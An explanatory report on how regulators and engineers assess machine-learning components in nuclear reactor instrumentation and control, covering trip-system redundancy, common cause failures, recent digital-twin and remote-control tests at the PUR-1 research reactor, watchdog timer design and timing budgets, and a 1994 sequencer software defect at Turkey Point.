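# Assessing machine-learning components in safety-critical digital instrumentation and control

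## What does a safety-critical control system do, and what can go wrong with it?

Digital instrumentation and control consists of the sensors, computers, software and actuators that measure, control and protect a plant. In a nuclear power station, this equipment reads pressures, temperatures, flows and neutron levels, moves valves and control rods to keep the plant in the state its operators want, and shuts the reactor down when a measurement reaches a preset limit. Refineries and chemical works have similar systems. Because the equipment can fail, engineers add timers that detect a stalled computer, backups that work differently from the original, and separate monitors that can override it.

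Many nuclear plants were built with analogue equipment. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2020) explains that the industry has been moving to digital replacements because analogue signals drift, the equipment is expensive to maintain and its suppliers are disappearing. The move has been slow because a plant has to show through a risk assessment that each new design is at least as safe as the old one. A machine-learning component is a newer kind of replacement, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out as explicit rules. How well the existing protections work around such a component depends on which failures they were designed to catch.

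### Control and protection

The control system runs the plant, continuously keeping power, pressure and water level within their normal ranges. The protection system rarely acts. It compares a set of measurements with fixed limits and, when the plant gets too close to one, triggers a trip, an automatic shutdown of the reactor.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, requires control and protection systems to be separate. Under the General Design Criteria, an appendix to Part 50 of its regulations, the protection system must still meet all its requirements after any single failure in the control system (Criterion 24). It must also keep the fuel within its design limits if the control system malfunctions, for example by accidentally withdrawing control rods (Criterion 25). Combustion Engineering, a US reactor builder, satisfied the separation rule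 by using entirely separate sensors for the two systems in its plants (*Reactor Protection System*, an NRC training manual, 2008).

The rules also classify equipment by how much the plant depends on it in an accident. The NRC defines safety-related equipment as equipment that must keep working during and after the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. This equipment keeps the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shuts the reactor down and keeps it shut down, or prevents or limits releases that could expose people off site. The trip system is safety-related.

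Equipment that is not safety-related faces no specific regulatory requirement except that it must not interfere with safety functions, according to *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. But if the plant's risk assessment shows that such a system does a lot to prevent accidents or make them less severe, it may get special treatment, with a quality programme between those for safety-related and non-safety-related equipment.

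### One signal, from sensor to control rod

The Combustion Engineering design is old and analogue, which makes it easy to follow. It has four separate channels, A to D, each with its own sensors. For example, each channel measures the pressure inside the containment, the building around the reactor, and sends the signal to a bistable, a comparator with two states. While the pressure is below the set point of 2.8 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, the bistable keeps a group of relays energised. At the set point, its output drops to zero, which de-energises the relays. Idaho National Laboratory's *Combustion Engineering (CE) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* counts between ten and sixteen such measurements in each channel, each of which can trip its own bistable.

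One bistable cannot shut the reactor down. Its relays open contacts in three logic matrices, small networks that each combine two channels. Four channels make six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), so there are six matrices. A matrix drops out only if the same measurement has reached its set point in both channels. Engineers call this a two-out-of-four vote. When any matrix drops out, it cuts the current to four control relays, and each of those opens two trip breakers. The breakers sit on two parallel supply routes and carry electricity to the magnetic jacks that hold up the control rods. Once at least one pair of breakers has opened on each route, the jacks lose power and the rods fall into the core.

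Two channels must trip on the same measurement to trip the reactor. In the NRC's worked example, a steam generator slowly leaks steam into the containment. Channel A reaches its limit for high containment pressure, and channel C then reaches its limit for low steam-generator pressure. The reactor keeps running because the two channels have tripped on different measurements. The CD matrix drops out and trips the reactor only when channel D also reaches the limit for low steam-generator pressure.

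Four channels let the system tolerate a failed sensor even while one channel is being tested. With a single channel, a sensor stuck at a normal reading prevents any trip. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, the second channel still works if a sensor sticks in the first, but a sensor that falsely gives an abnormal reading shuts the plant down unnecessarily, and testing one channel leaves the plant relying on the other. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote tolerate one failure of either kind. To test one of the three, however, technicians put it in the tripped condition, and until they finish, either of the remaining two can shut the plant down alone. With four channels, they can bypass the one under test, and the other three still vote two-out-of-three.

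The relays carry current during normal operation and lose it to trip the reactor, so a power cut has the same effect as a trip signal. This meets Criterion 23, which requires a protection system to fail into a safe state if it loses power or is disconnected. Losing one of the four power supplies opens half the breakers, but neither trips the reactor nor prevents a trip. In the matrices that drew on the lost supply, a signal from one other channel is then enough to cause a trip. The breakers also have two release mechanisms, a coil that releases when it loses current and another that acts when it receives current.

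Other designs use the same sequence of sensor, threshold, vote and breaker but implement it differently. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes two logic trains in place of the six matrices. In digital designs, processors do the comparing and voting.

### Faults in one channel and faults in all of them

Faults such as a burnt-out relay coil, a drifting transmitter or a cracked solder joint occur at random, usually in one place at a time, and the arrangement above handles them well. It has redundancy, meaning that several channels perform the same function, so the function survives the loss of one. The channels also have independence, meaning that physical, electrical and communication separation stops a failure in one from spreading to the others. Without independence, redundancy is much less effective, because one short circuit could disable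 several channels at once.

Criterion 21 makes this testable through the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single failure cause the loss of the protection function. In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, "multiple failures resulting from a single occurrence are considered to be a single failure". If one short circuit burns out three cards, the designer has to count that as one failure and show that the system survives it.

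A design fault, by contrast, can affect every channel at once. Suppose a programmer wrote the threshold comparison so that it mishandles readings above a certain value. All four channels run the same code and receive nearly the same reading, so they fail within the same second and the vote is unanimous but wrong. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and adding a fifth identical channel would not prevent it.

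In *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance for staff who review digital systems, the NRC warns that such a defect can survive design checks and testing and stay hidden until an unusual plant condition triggers it. It adds that nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail unless the design is fairly simple. The NRC considers a system vulnerable if its redundant parts have identical requirements or designs, run identical copies of software, or depend on each other in unnoticed ways, such as through a shared network. The system may fail by doing nothing when the plant needs it or by acting when nothing is wrong.

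In *Systems engineering for nuclear I&C* (2021), the engineer Björn Wahlström attributes part of the difficulty to designers' freedom to make software almost arbitrarily complex. He argues that people can prove the absence of design errors only in restricted cases, so confidence in the product has to rest partly on confidence in the process that made it.

Using identical copies is normal practice. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) describes the APR-1400, a Korean reactor in which 16 identical processors do the voting and a single fault could defeat all of them.

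*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) estimates software failure probabilities for a four-division digital trip system. The probability that software causes a single bistable processor to fail on its own is about 1.6 in 10,000, and the probability that a shared fault disables the bistable processors in every division is about 8.5 in a million. If the failures were unrelated, the probability of four processors failing together would be below one in a million billion. The first two figures come from a model of human error during software development, not from counted failures, so they are rough.

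In the same study, Zhang and colleagues put the failure probability of the whole trip system at about 1.3 in a million, which is lower than their figure for losing all the bistable processors. That can only be right if the design they modelled has a way to open the breakers without those processors.

Engineers use "diversity" to mean performing one function by different means, so that one design fault does not defeat every channel. Criterion 22 calls for it "to the extent practical". Diversity may mean a second trip system built on different technology, or a second measurement. The leaking steam generator, for example, raises the containment pressure and lowers its own, so a fault confined to one of those pressure trips leaves the other working. Whether two separately written programs fail independently is a harder question, which has its own literature.

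These concerns date back to at least 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common failures. The General Design Criteria of 1971 listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters not yet settled, and the CustomsMobile copy still had that passage in August 2026. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* page, updated in May 2026, lists common cause failure among the agency's ongoing research topics.

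The NRC does not apply the single-failure criterion to shared software defects, although a literal reading of "single occurrence" might seem to include them. Random single failures are likely at some point in a plant's life, so the basic design has to cope with them. Common cause failures from hidden digital design defects count as "beyond design-basis events", and applicants may analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of the most pessimistic ones. This distinction matters a good deal for a component whose errors are nearly all design faults.

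Timing can go wrong as well. The hazard analysis that Zhang and colleagues use lists four ways for a control signal to be unsafe: it is missing when needed, it is present when not needed, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. A trip that arrives after the fuel has overheated is no better than a missing one. Some power surges are too quick for the high-pressure trip to protect against, which is one reason the Combustion Engineering design has a separate trip on power. Reviewers therefore look for what Al Rashdan and colleagues call deterministic behaviour, meaning that the system responds predictably and repeatably. A designer has to know the longest time the computer can take, because a good average does not rule out a late response.

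A safe failure state is easier to define for some functions than for others. A trip has an obvious one, because a reactor with its rods in the core is shut down. Emergency cooling has to start pumps and keep them running, so switching it off is not safe, and a controller that freezes may leave a valve in the wrong position. Criterion 23 allows for such cases by also accepting a failure state that the designer can show to be acceptable on some other basis.

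### A component with no written rule

The reactor power trip follows a simple rule. Its set point is 10 percentage points above the current power, with a floor of about 30% and a ceiling of 106.5%. The set point falls automatically when power falls, but rises only when an operator presses a button. A reviewer can read the rule and the circuit or code, then test whether they match at 30%, at 106.5% and at difficult points in between.

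A neural network has no such rule inside it. It is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Engineers train it on examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "fire" or "no fire". An algorithm repeatedly measures the error and adjusts the weights a little to reduce it. A separate validation set helps the engineers decide when to stop, and they hold back a test set, usually 10 to 20% of the data, for a final check on examples that played no part in training. If they then fix the weights, the network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, and in common designs it always takes the same number of steps. The engineers can state the overall requirement (report a fire) and count right and wrong answers in the test, but they have no specification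 for the network's parts. No document explains why a given weight has its value, so they have nothing to check the weights against line by line.

Al Rashdan and colleagues accept that reviewing the design of such a network is not always feasible. As an example of what testing can miss, they describe a fire detector that starts to flag firemen as fire because its training pictures often included one. The detector could still score well if the test pictures also often included a fireman. It would also have no broken part or mistyped instruction.

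The error is a design fault, so copying the model into four channels copies the error too. Even two different models may share it if their makers trained them on the same public images. Retraining changes the model's weights, and Al Rashdan and colleagues treat that as a design change, which the plant has to control as carefully as the original design. The same applies to a model that keeps adjusting itself in service.

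### What the model is allowed to do

How much a model's errors matter depends on where its output goes. The table ranks five possible roles from least to most consequential, based on how much protection remains between a wrong output and an accident.

| Role of the model | What a wrong output can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an instrument | Put a false value in a log, or hide a faulty sensor | The instrument itself, which a person can go and read; the other channels; the protection system |
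| Estimating an unmeasured quantity | Supply a false value that no gauge directly contradicts | Related measurements; the operators; the protection system |
| Advising an operator | Prompt a wrong action, or delay a right one | The operator's own judgement; the protection system |
| Controlling the process | Push the plant the wrong way at once | The protection system |
| Initiating a trip | Leave the reactor running when it should stop, or stop it for no reason | Other channels, if they do not share the fault; a diverse trip system or a manual trip |

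Where a component's output goes matters more than the name of its role. An estimate sent to a display is a mild case, but the same estimate sent directly to the trip logic belongs in the bottom row. Advice can also come close to control when an operator has only seconds to decide and no other source to consult.

Errors in the last two roles also come to light differently. People notice a bad controller because it disturbs the plant, possibly after the protection system has shut the reactor down. A fault in a trip function may go unnoticed for years, because the function isn't called on until the plant needs it and periodic tests exercise it only on the inputs that somebody thought to try.

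### Two cameras

Idaho National Laboratory has built prototypes for two jobs that take up many staff hours a day, and Al Rashdan and colleagues use both as test cases. Both take over visual work from a person, but neither moves a control rod.

The first prototype reads analogue gauges. Nuclear plants have several thousand analogue instruments, and operators walk round to read them and log the values by hand. In the prototype, a camera films a gauge, a trained model reads the value from the image, and a digital system compares that value with acceptance limits. A camera in a control room cannot face every gauge squarely, so the laboratory developed a method for reading gauges at an angle.

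In the test case, cameras read the gauges of a safety-related system that the plant's operating rules require staff to check periodically. In the Combustion Engineering design, this channel check compares all four instruments that measure the same quantity to see whether one has drifted. The camera system only monitors and cannot start any shutdown equipment, which puts it in the top row of the table, but a misreading can still cause harm. If the model reports that a drifting gauge agrees with the others, the plant keeps running with three good channels while its staff believe it has four, and the vote among the channels is weaker than they think when the next fault occurs. Because the camera would replace a required check, the plant would need the NRC's approval for a change to its licence.

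The second prototype is a substitute for a fire watch. When a plant takes part of its fire protection out of service for repair, or when workers do something that could start a fire, a person inspects the area at set intervals. Some areas require a visit every six hours or once in a 12-hour shift, and others every hour. The strictest kind is called a continuous watch, although a visit every 15 minutes can satisfy it. The laboratory's prototype is a video camera with a model that detects flames and smoke, and it could first take the form of a mobile unit on a cart or in a suitcase.

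Using a model to watch camera images for fire is also a kind of instrument reading, but with fewer backups. A human fire watch is often posted because the normal detection or suppression equipment is out of service, so there may be nothing else nearby to catch a fire that the model misses. However, a working camera monitors the area continuously, while a fire that starts just after an hourly human round has most of an hour to grow before anyone returns.

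The approval route also differs. A plant that follows the older, prescriptive fire rules could probably deploy one such unit based on its own documented safety evaluation, without prior NRC approval. Deploying many units could affect the plant's ability to shut down safely after a fire, and would probably need prior approval. Al Rashdan and colleagues set that difference aside and assess both cameras against each requirement as though they were safety-related.

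## Where is machine learning used in or near reactor control today?

As of late 2026, all American nuclear plants can get machine-learning assistants that search documents. The use of machine learning in reactor control is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026, researchers in Idaho automatically adjusted the power of a small research reactor in Indiana, and they used a trained model in the second half of the test. The table shows where each use falls among the five roles, from reading an instrument to initiating a trip.

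| Use | Role | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Document assistants | None of the five, unless someone acts on an answer, which makes it advice | Available to US plants after a six-month pilot |
| Digital twins that reconstruct or forecast a reactor's state | Estimating an unmeasured quantity; advising an operator | Live on a research reactor; simulation for a large commercial design |
| Load-following strategies for large reactors | Advising an operator, or controlling | Simulation |
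| Remote power adjustment at Purdue University | Controlling, through one auxiliary rod | Hardware |
| Supervisory control of new reactor designs | Controlling | Simulation and proposals |

No trained model initiates a trip in any of these uses, but a handful of projects is too few to establish that no regulator has licensed a model to do so.

### Document assistants

Atomic Canyon, a company that builds AI tools for the nuclear industry, launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) on 20 August 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it is open to commercial plants that belong to the industry bodies that helped develop it. One part of NIVA uses NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other searches records of operating experience by meaning instead of by keyword.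 The models that retrieve these records were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data.

A sister product, Neutron, searches a plant's procedures, maintenance history and licensing documents. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed it in November 2024. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users of NIVA during the pilot. Atomic Canyon, the vendor, describes the launch as the move from pilots to everyday use, but that description is about what plants can now get, and the article includes no count of the plants that have adopted it.

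These assistants do not operate valves or rods, so a wrong answer can affect the plant only if someone acts on it. An engineer might, for example, follow a requirement that no longer applies. Answers can affect the plant more directly as the questions become more operational. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant, which a technician could ask what to do about a faulty pump.

Purdue University has a similar assistant at PUR-1, its research reactor in Indiana. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) shows it answering a question about the reactor's interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The assistant displays the source passages next to its answer so the operator can check the answer against them.

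### Digital twins for monitoring

A digital twin is a computer model of a plant, updated with live measurements from the plant. Theos and colleagues note that most nuclear twins are still conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test environments, and that researchers have validated only a few in operating reactors.

One prototype for the HPR1000, a large Chinese pressurised-water reactor, predicts how neutrons and power are distributed through the core, which puts it in the estimating role. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) reports that Gong and colleagues tested a machine-learning version in core simulations, varying the age of the fuel, the rod positions, the power and the coolant temperature. They found the accuracy acceptable for engineering purposes. The review also notes that such a model cannot keep up in real time if it needs retraining whenever reactor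 conditions change.

Purdue University completed a digital twin of its PUR-1 reactor in 2023, and the twin runs alongside the real reactor. PUR-1 dates from 1962 and sits in a pool of water that cools it by natural circulation. Its output is roughly that of ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). In 2019 it became the first US reactor with an NRC licence for fully digital instrumentation and control.

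The twin updates once a second and, among other things, estimates what the reactor's few sensors cannot measure. A detailed neutron calculation took about two hours at first and 18 minutes after the team optimised it, which is still far too slow for one-second updates. So the team ran about 2,500 of these calculations in advance and trained a neural network on the results. The network produces a three-dimensional map of the neutron flux from the rod positions almost instantly.

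The network's error averaged 3.62% against the simulations, but reached 70% in places near the rods and the edges, where the flux is low and small differences produce large percentage errors. Its error averaged 17.81% against real measurements from gold foils irradiated at the edge of the core, compared with 6.75% for the original simulation. Testing the network only against simulated data would have greatly understated its error.

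Theos and colleagues then followed the reactor through two cycles in which operators raised it to 10% power, then to 65%, and brought it back to zero. The twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. The demonstration used the twin only for advice. An operator started a forecast before moving a rod and then decided what to do. An error of that size is tolerable when a person can compare the forecast with the instruments. It would be much harder to accept in a trip function, as the reactor's licence shows.

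The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for PUR-1 caps power at 12 kilowatts. Staff calculate the trip set points from an operating level of at most 10 kilowatts, 2 kilowatts below the cap. If the twin's average error also applied near the cap, it would be about 1.1 kilowatts, more than half of that difference.

### The PUR-1 control test

The control test became public in July 2026. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes it as the first time a geographically distributed system had remotely and automatically adjusted a research reactor's power in real time. A team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois linked computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia. From Idaho, the researchers sent movement instructions to an auxiliary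 rod to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady, without anyone at the reactor moving a control rod by hand.

The auxiliary rod is almost certainly the one that Theos and colleagues describe. It is separate from PUR-1's three control rods and consists of indium foils, which absorb neutrons, in a sealed plastic container that a motor moves in the reactor pool. It belongs to a testbed with its own controller. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, and the twin can send commands only to the testbed. This separation is the most important feature of the test, because a bad command could have put the auxiliary rod in the wrong place but could not have reached the main rods or the trip system.

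In the first stage, the researchers used a conventional automatic adjustment system, which Idaho National Laboratory calls a digital control loop, and no trained model moved the rod. In the second stage they added a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The laboratory describes this model as running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the same order of events but describes the model as doing the simulating itself. Neither account explains whether the model's output went straight to the rod or only adjusted the conventional loop. The safest reading is that a conventional algorithm controlled the power of a real reactor from Idaho, and that a trained model then played some further part.

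Purdue's paper lists three ways to drive the auxiliary rod. The simplest is a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The other two are reinforcement learning and model predictive control, which simulates the reactor's upcoming behavior, picks the best series of rod movements and repeats the process as new measurements arrive. The predictive controller has explicit limits on reactor power, on how fast power may change and on reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from a steady state. If the network drops measurements, a separate estimator uses the physics equations to project the reactor's state until the data return.

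### Limits and protection at PUR-1

The amount of reactivity a rod can add matters because some neutrons from fission emerge late. Most are released at once and are called prompt neutrons, but in PUR-1 about 0.75% are delayed, with average delays between a third of a second and 75 seconds. The chain reaction is steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. If each generation is larger by less than 0.75%, growth still depends on the delayed neutrons, and power rises slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Above that, the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone, and power can rise much faster because they live for a ten-thousandth of a second or less.

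The key figure is therefore the most reactivity the auxiliary rod could add over its whole travel, compared with that 0.75%. Theos and colleagues call the rod's effect small. They measured it by moving the rod in small steps while an operator compensated for each change. Idaho National Laboratory's announcement gives neither the reactor's power during the July test nor the size of the reactivity changes.

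The reactor's ordinary protection stayed in place throughout. Its safety system can trip the reactor whatever the remote software is doing, and the two main shutdown rods can separate from their drives to shut it down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence also defines a shutdown margin, which assumes that the most effective rod is stuck in its worst position and that the operators do nothing further. PUR-1's technical specifications, published by the NRC, require staff to check each automatic shutdown signal before the day's first start-up. Only people with an NRC licence may operate the reactor's controls. The laboratory's announcement doesn't identify the individual trips or the operators on duty, but it stresses that the safety controls could override the software.

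So the test belongs in the controlling row of the table, but its conditions were unusually forgiving because the reactor was tiny and the auxiliary rod was separate from its main controls. The test is good evidence that this kind of remote control can work over a network, but only weak evidence about how a learned controller would behave in a power station, where the same command could change the power output by far more.

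Purdue is also working on a design that gives trained models a larger role. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, describes it in slides for a microreactor programme review. Trained models first identify the reactor's state, such as start-up or constant power, and look for abnormal signals. Fixed rules then narrow the list of permitted actions. Another trained model forecasts the effect of each remaining action, and a scoring system discards any that would break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest.

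The final check seems to depend on the model's forecast, so if the model wrongly predicts that a rod movement is harmless, the check will not block it. Protection then depends on the fixed rules applied before the check and the independent trip system behind it. Chatzidakis also warns that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit performance, which is a problem for any model that has to recognise those conditions. The slides list the design as complete and include load-following tests, but the project's stated goal is still to validate it experimentally.

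### Control studies in simulation

Researchers have tried to control reactors with neural networks since at least the 1990s. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning controllers in several recent studies followed changes in power better than PID controllers with fixed settings. That is a fairly modest benchmark, because engineers can also retune a PID controller or give it different settings at different power levels.

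Much of this work concerns load following, in which a reactor raises and lowers its output to match grid demand. Load following is difficult because each power change alters the amount of xenon, a neutron-absorbing fission product, over the following hours. Operators compensate with the control rods and with boron dissolved in the coolant. Predictive control suits the problem, but simulating a whole plant repeatedly takes a lot of computation.

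*Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) trains a model to imitate a predictive controller, using a simplified reactor simulation and a half-hour horizon. The action it calculates is how much a human operator should dilute or add boron. The paper treats this as control, but it would be advice if a person carried out the action. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) describes OAPS, an existing tool that gives control-room operators this kind of advice in real time. Its recommendations come from precalculated optimal strategies, so OAPS is not in itself an example of machine learning in a control room.

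Another approach keeps the conventional controller and adds a learned one. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* (2025) examines what happens when the learned controller's signal fails. The combination coped well when the signal disappeared, but less well when it stuck at one value, because a stuck signal keeps pushing the plant. In both cases the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually returned it to a steady state. The researchers hope that existing plants may one day use the arrangement to follow demand more aggressively.

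*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses the learned component for higher-level decisions, choosing power targets and managing pump maintenance for a reactor concept cooled by molten fluoride salt. A separate program checks each target against the plant's constraints before passing it on. The framework shows how the parts could fit together, but because it relies on a simplified model of the reactor, it doesn't show how they would perform in a working plant.

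Other industries have gone further in using learned control on physical equipment. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a reinforcement-learning system, trained on past operating data, that its developers deployed in four coal-fired power stations. It also cites commercial cooling systems in which learned control used 9% to 13% less energy than conventional controllers. However, a nuclear assessor can't determine from energy savings how often a controller makes a dangerous mistake.

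### Announced and proposed work

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, propose a digital twin good enough to help control a microreactor. Their company, MSBAI, has applied the underlying software to aerodynamics and satellite tracking. In the proposed design, learned models produce candidate actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics calculations determine the decision. The company has tried its learning method on reactor anomaly detection, but several parts of the reactor control system are still research targets.

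Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that aims to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. The Genesis Mission is the department's programme for using AI to speed up work such as the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. The PUR-1 test served the same programme and ran partly on Microsoft's cloud, but it can't be counted as a result of the $60 million because Idaho National Laboratory attributes the test's funding to the Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme.

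## What does a watchdog timer catch, and would it notice a wrong neural network?

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a computer restarts by sending it a short signal in every working cycle. If the program hangs, the signals stop, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer resets the computer or switches its outputs to a safe state. The timer has no access to the measurements or to the result of the calculation, so a neural network that misreads a gauge and delivers the wrong value on time will never set it off.

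### From a missed signal to a safe state

Many control computers repeat a fixed cycle of reading inputs, calculating, writing outputs and checking themselves. A draft of the NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program sets the watchdog at the start of each cycle and resets it at the end, and a cycle that overruns produces an error. A reset at the end of the cycle shows that the program reached its last step. If a programmer instead puts the reset in a separate routine that runs off the system clock, that routine can keep resetting the watchdog long after the main calculation has stopped.

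The watchdog's response to a timeout depends on the plant. *Flexible Development of Dependability Services* (De Florio, Donatelli and Dondossola, 2002) sets out requirements for electricity substations, where the watchdog must disconnect a computer that cannot recover in time, force its outputs into a preset configuration, and alert the operator. Its timeout is one or two program cycles. In a reactor trip channel, the equivalent is to de-energise the relays, so that the stalled channel votes for a trip. Emergency cooling has no equivalent safe output, so a restart with an alarm may be better if a second set of pumps is standing by.

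A restart can clear a temporary fault. An NRC document on the ALS platform, a family of digital modules for plant safety systems, explains that radiation can corrupt a processor's memory and make its behaviour unpredictable, so microprocessor designs typically include a watchdog. ALS has no watchdog. Engineers configure the logic circuits in its chips for a single task. The platform runs differently built circuits in parallel and raises an alarm if their results disagree.

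Restarting does not fix a programming mistake, because the same input will hang the program again. The channel also gives no protection while it restarts, unless the watchdog has first put the outputs in their safe state.

### Simple, windowed and question-and-answer watchdogs

The simplest watchdog accepts a signal at any time before the timeout, so it can miss a fault that makes the program run too fast, for example by skipping the calculation and jumping to the end of the cycle.

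A windowed watchdog also treats an early signal as a failure. AMD's *Window Watchdog Timer Mode* (2026) describes a chip in which each countdown begins with a closed window and continues with an open one, and the designer sets the length of both. NAI's *User Watchdog Timer Module Manual* describes a similar circuit that disables a module's outputs if the software crashes or signals during the "quiet time". That circuit stays inactive until the software sends its first signal, so it cannot catch a start-up crash that happens before then.

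AMD's chip also has a question-and-answer mode, in which the timer supplies a value and the computer has to return the matching answer in time. A designer can make each stage of the program contribute part of the answer, so that skipping a stage or running the stages in the wrong order produces a wrong answer. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* lists the techniques that IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard for industry, recommends for this purpose, including watchdogs with a separate clock, with or without a window, and a combination of timing checks and checks on the program's sequence. Even this combination only establishes that the program took the right path, and the answer the computer returns does not depend on what the gauge showed.

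### Why the timer needs its own clock and power

A watchdog can also be a software task that counts down while it waits for messages from the tasks it supervises. De Florio and colleagues require it to have a higher priority than those tasks, since a runaway task could otherwise keep it from running. Running the watchdog on the same computer gives faster detection and adds less load, but running it on another computer lowers the chance that one failure stops both the program and its watchdog without anyone noticing.

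If a watchdog timer and the processor share an oscillator and it stops, the program and the countdown stop together. If the oscillator drops to half speed, each cycle takes twice as long, but so does the timeout, so the delay goes undetected. A hardware timer with its own oscillator avoids much of this problem.

Power supplies raise the same difficulty. If the computer's supply fails, a timer that shares it fails too, while a timer with its own supply can still switch the outputs. Designers can also wire the outputs to go to a safe state when power is lost, as in the Combustion Engineering trip relays. That may not help if the voltage sags enough to disrupt the processor and the timer but not enough to release the relays.

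The watchdog can fail too, so De Florio and colleagues tried groups of three. If any one of the three can raise the alarm, the group still works after two have stopped working, but false alarms become more likely. Requiring all three to agree makes false alarms rarer, but then a single watchdog that stops working prevents the group from raising the alarm. A two-out-of-three vote falls between these two options, for the same reasons as in the trip channels.

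### Working out the timeout

The plant's safety analysis sets how soon a protective action must take effect, which determines the longest acceptable timeout. Suppose the analysis allows 1,000 milliseconds between a pressure crossing its limit and the trip breakers opening, and the computer's cycle takes 50 milliseconds.

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Sensing the pressure and sending a digital value to the computer | 400 |
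| Finishing the cycle already under way | 50 |
| Watchdog timeout | To be found |
| Switching the computer's output to its safe state | 20 |
| Opening the breakers | 150 |
| Margin | 100 |
| Total allowed | 1,000 |

In the worst case, the new value arrives just after the computer has read its inputs. The computer finishes that cycle with the old value, signals the watchdog, starts the next cycle and hangs. The countdown has just restarted, so the full timeout must pass before the watchdog acts. The known entries add up to 720 milliseconds, which leaves 280 milliseconds for the timeout. If the timer's clock might run 10% slow, the timeout must be set lower, to about 250 milliseconds.

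The timeout also has a lower limit, because a setting shorter than the longest healthy cycle would trip a working computer. Two cycles, or 100 milliseconds, would be well within both limits here.

A slower program raises the shortest usable timeout and lowers the longest acceptable one. If a model replaces a simple comparison and the cycle grows to 200 milliseconds, the longest acceptable timeout falls to 130 milliseconds. That is shorter than a healthy cycle, so no setting works. With these numbers, the cycle cannot exceed 165 milliseconds.

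The calculation matters most when the same input stalls the computers in every channel of a trip system at once.

The NRC guidance calls for a timing budget of this kind, covering every message and calculation between the sensor and the actuator. Such a budget is difficult to check, according to the guidance, because tests can hardly cover every load and analysis predicts extreme times that cannot occur. Designers therefore often use both methods.

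### The self-test at Turkey Point

Digital safety systems usually test themselves in other ways too. The NRC's *Guidance on Self-Test and Surveillance Test Provisions* (2016) lists watchdogs among the typical self-tests, along with checks on memory, communication channels and data. It describes self-testing as most effective against random hardware failures, and says the benefit should outweigh the extra failures that the self-test may cause. Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, had already had this problem.

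In 1991 the plant put four load sequencers into service on its Units 3 and 4. These programmable controllers start emergency equipment in a set order, so that the pumps do not overload the power supply. In automatic mode, each sequencer ran a 16-hour self-test cycle that simulated an emergency about once an hour. A real emergency signal should have stopped the test and started the equipment.

On 3 November 1994, Unit 3 was at full power and staff were testing Unit 4's emergency equipment during a refuelling outage. The test produced a safety-injection signal, which calls for emergency cooling water and should also have started the pumps on the Unit 3 side. One of those pumps did not start because its sequencer, which had received the signal and dropped out of its self-test without an alarm, never sent the start command. The owner, Florida Power & Light, traces the failure to the software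 in its event report, which appears as the NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995).

Five of the simulated emergencies set an inhibit, a command that blocks equipment from starting. If a real signal arrived 15 seconds or more into one of these tests, the test signal cleared, but the real signal kept the inhibit in place. According to an NRC inspection report (1994), the inhibit was intended to let operators reset the safety-injection signal after an accident combined with a loss of outside power, without stopping the cooling equipment. The designer had mistakenly also applied it to accidents with outside power still available.

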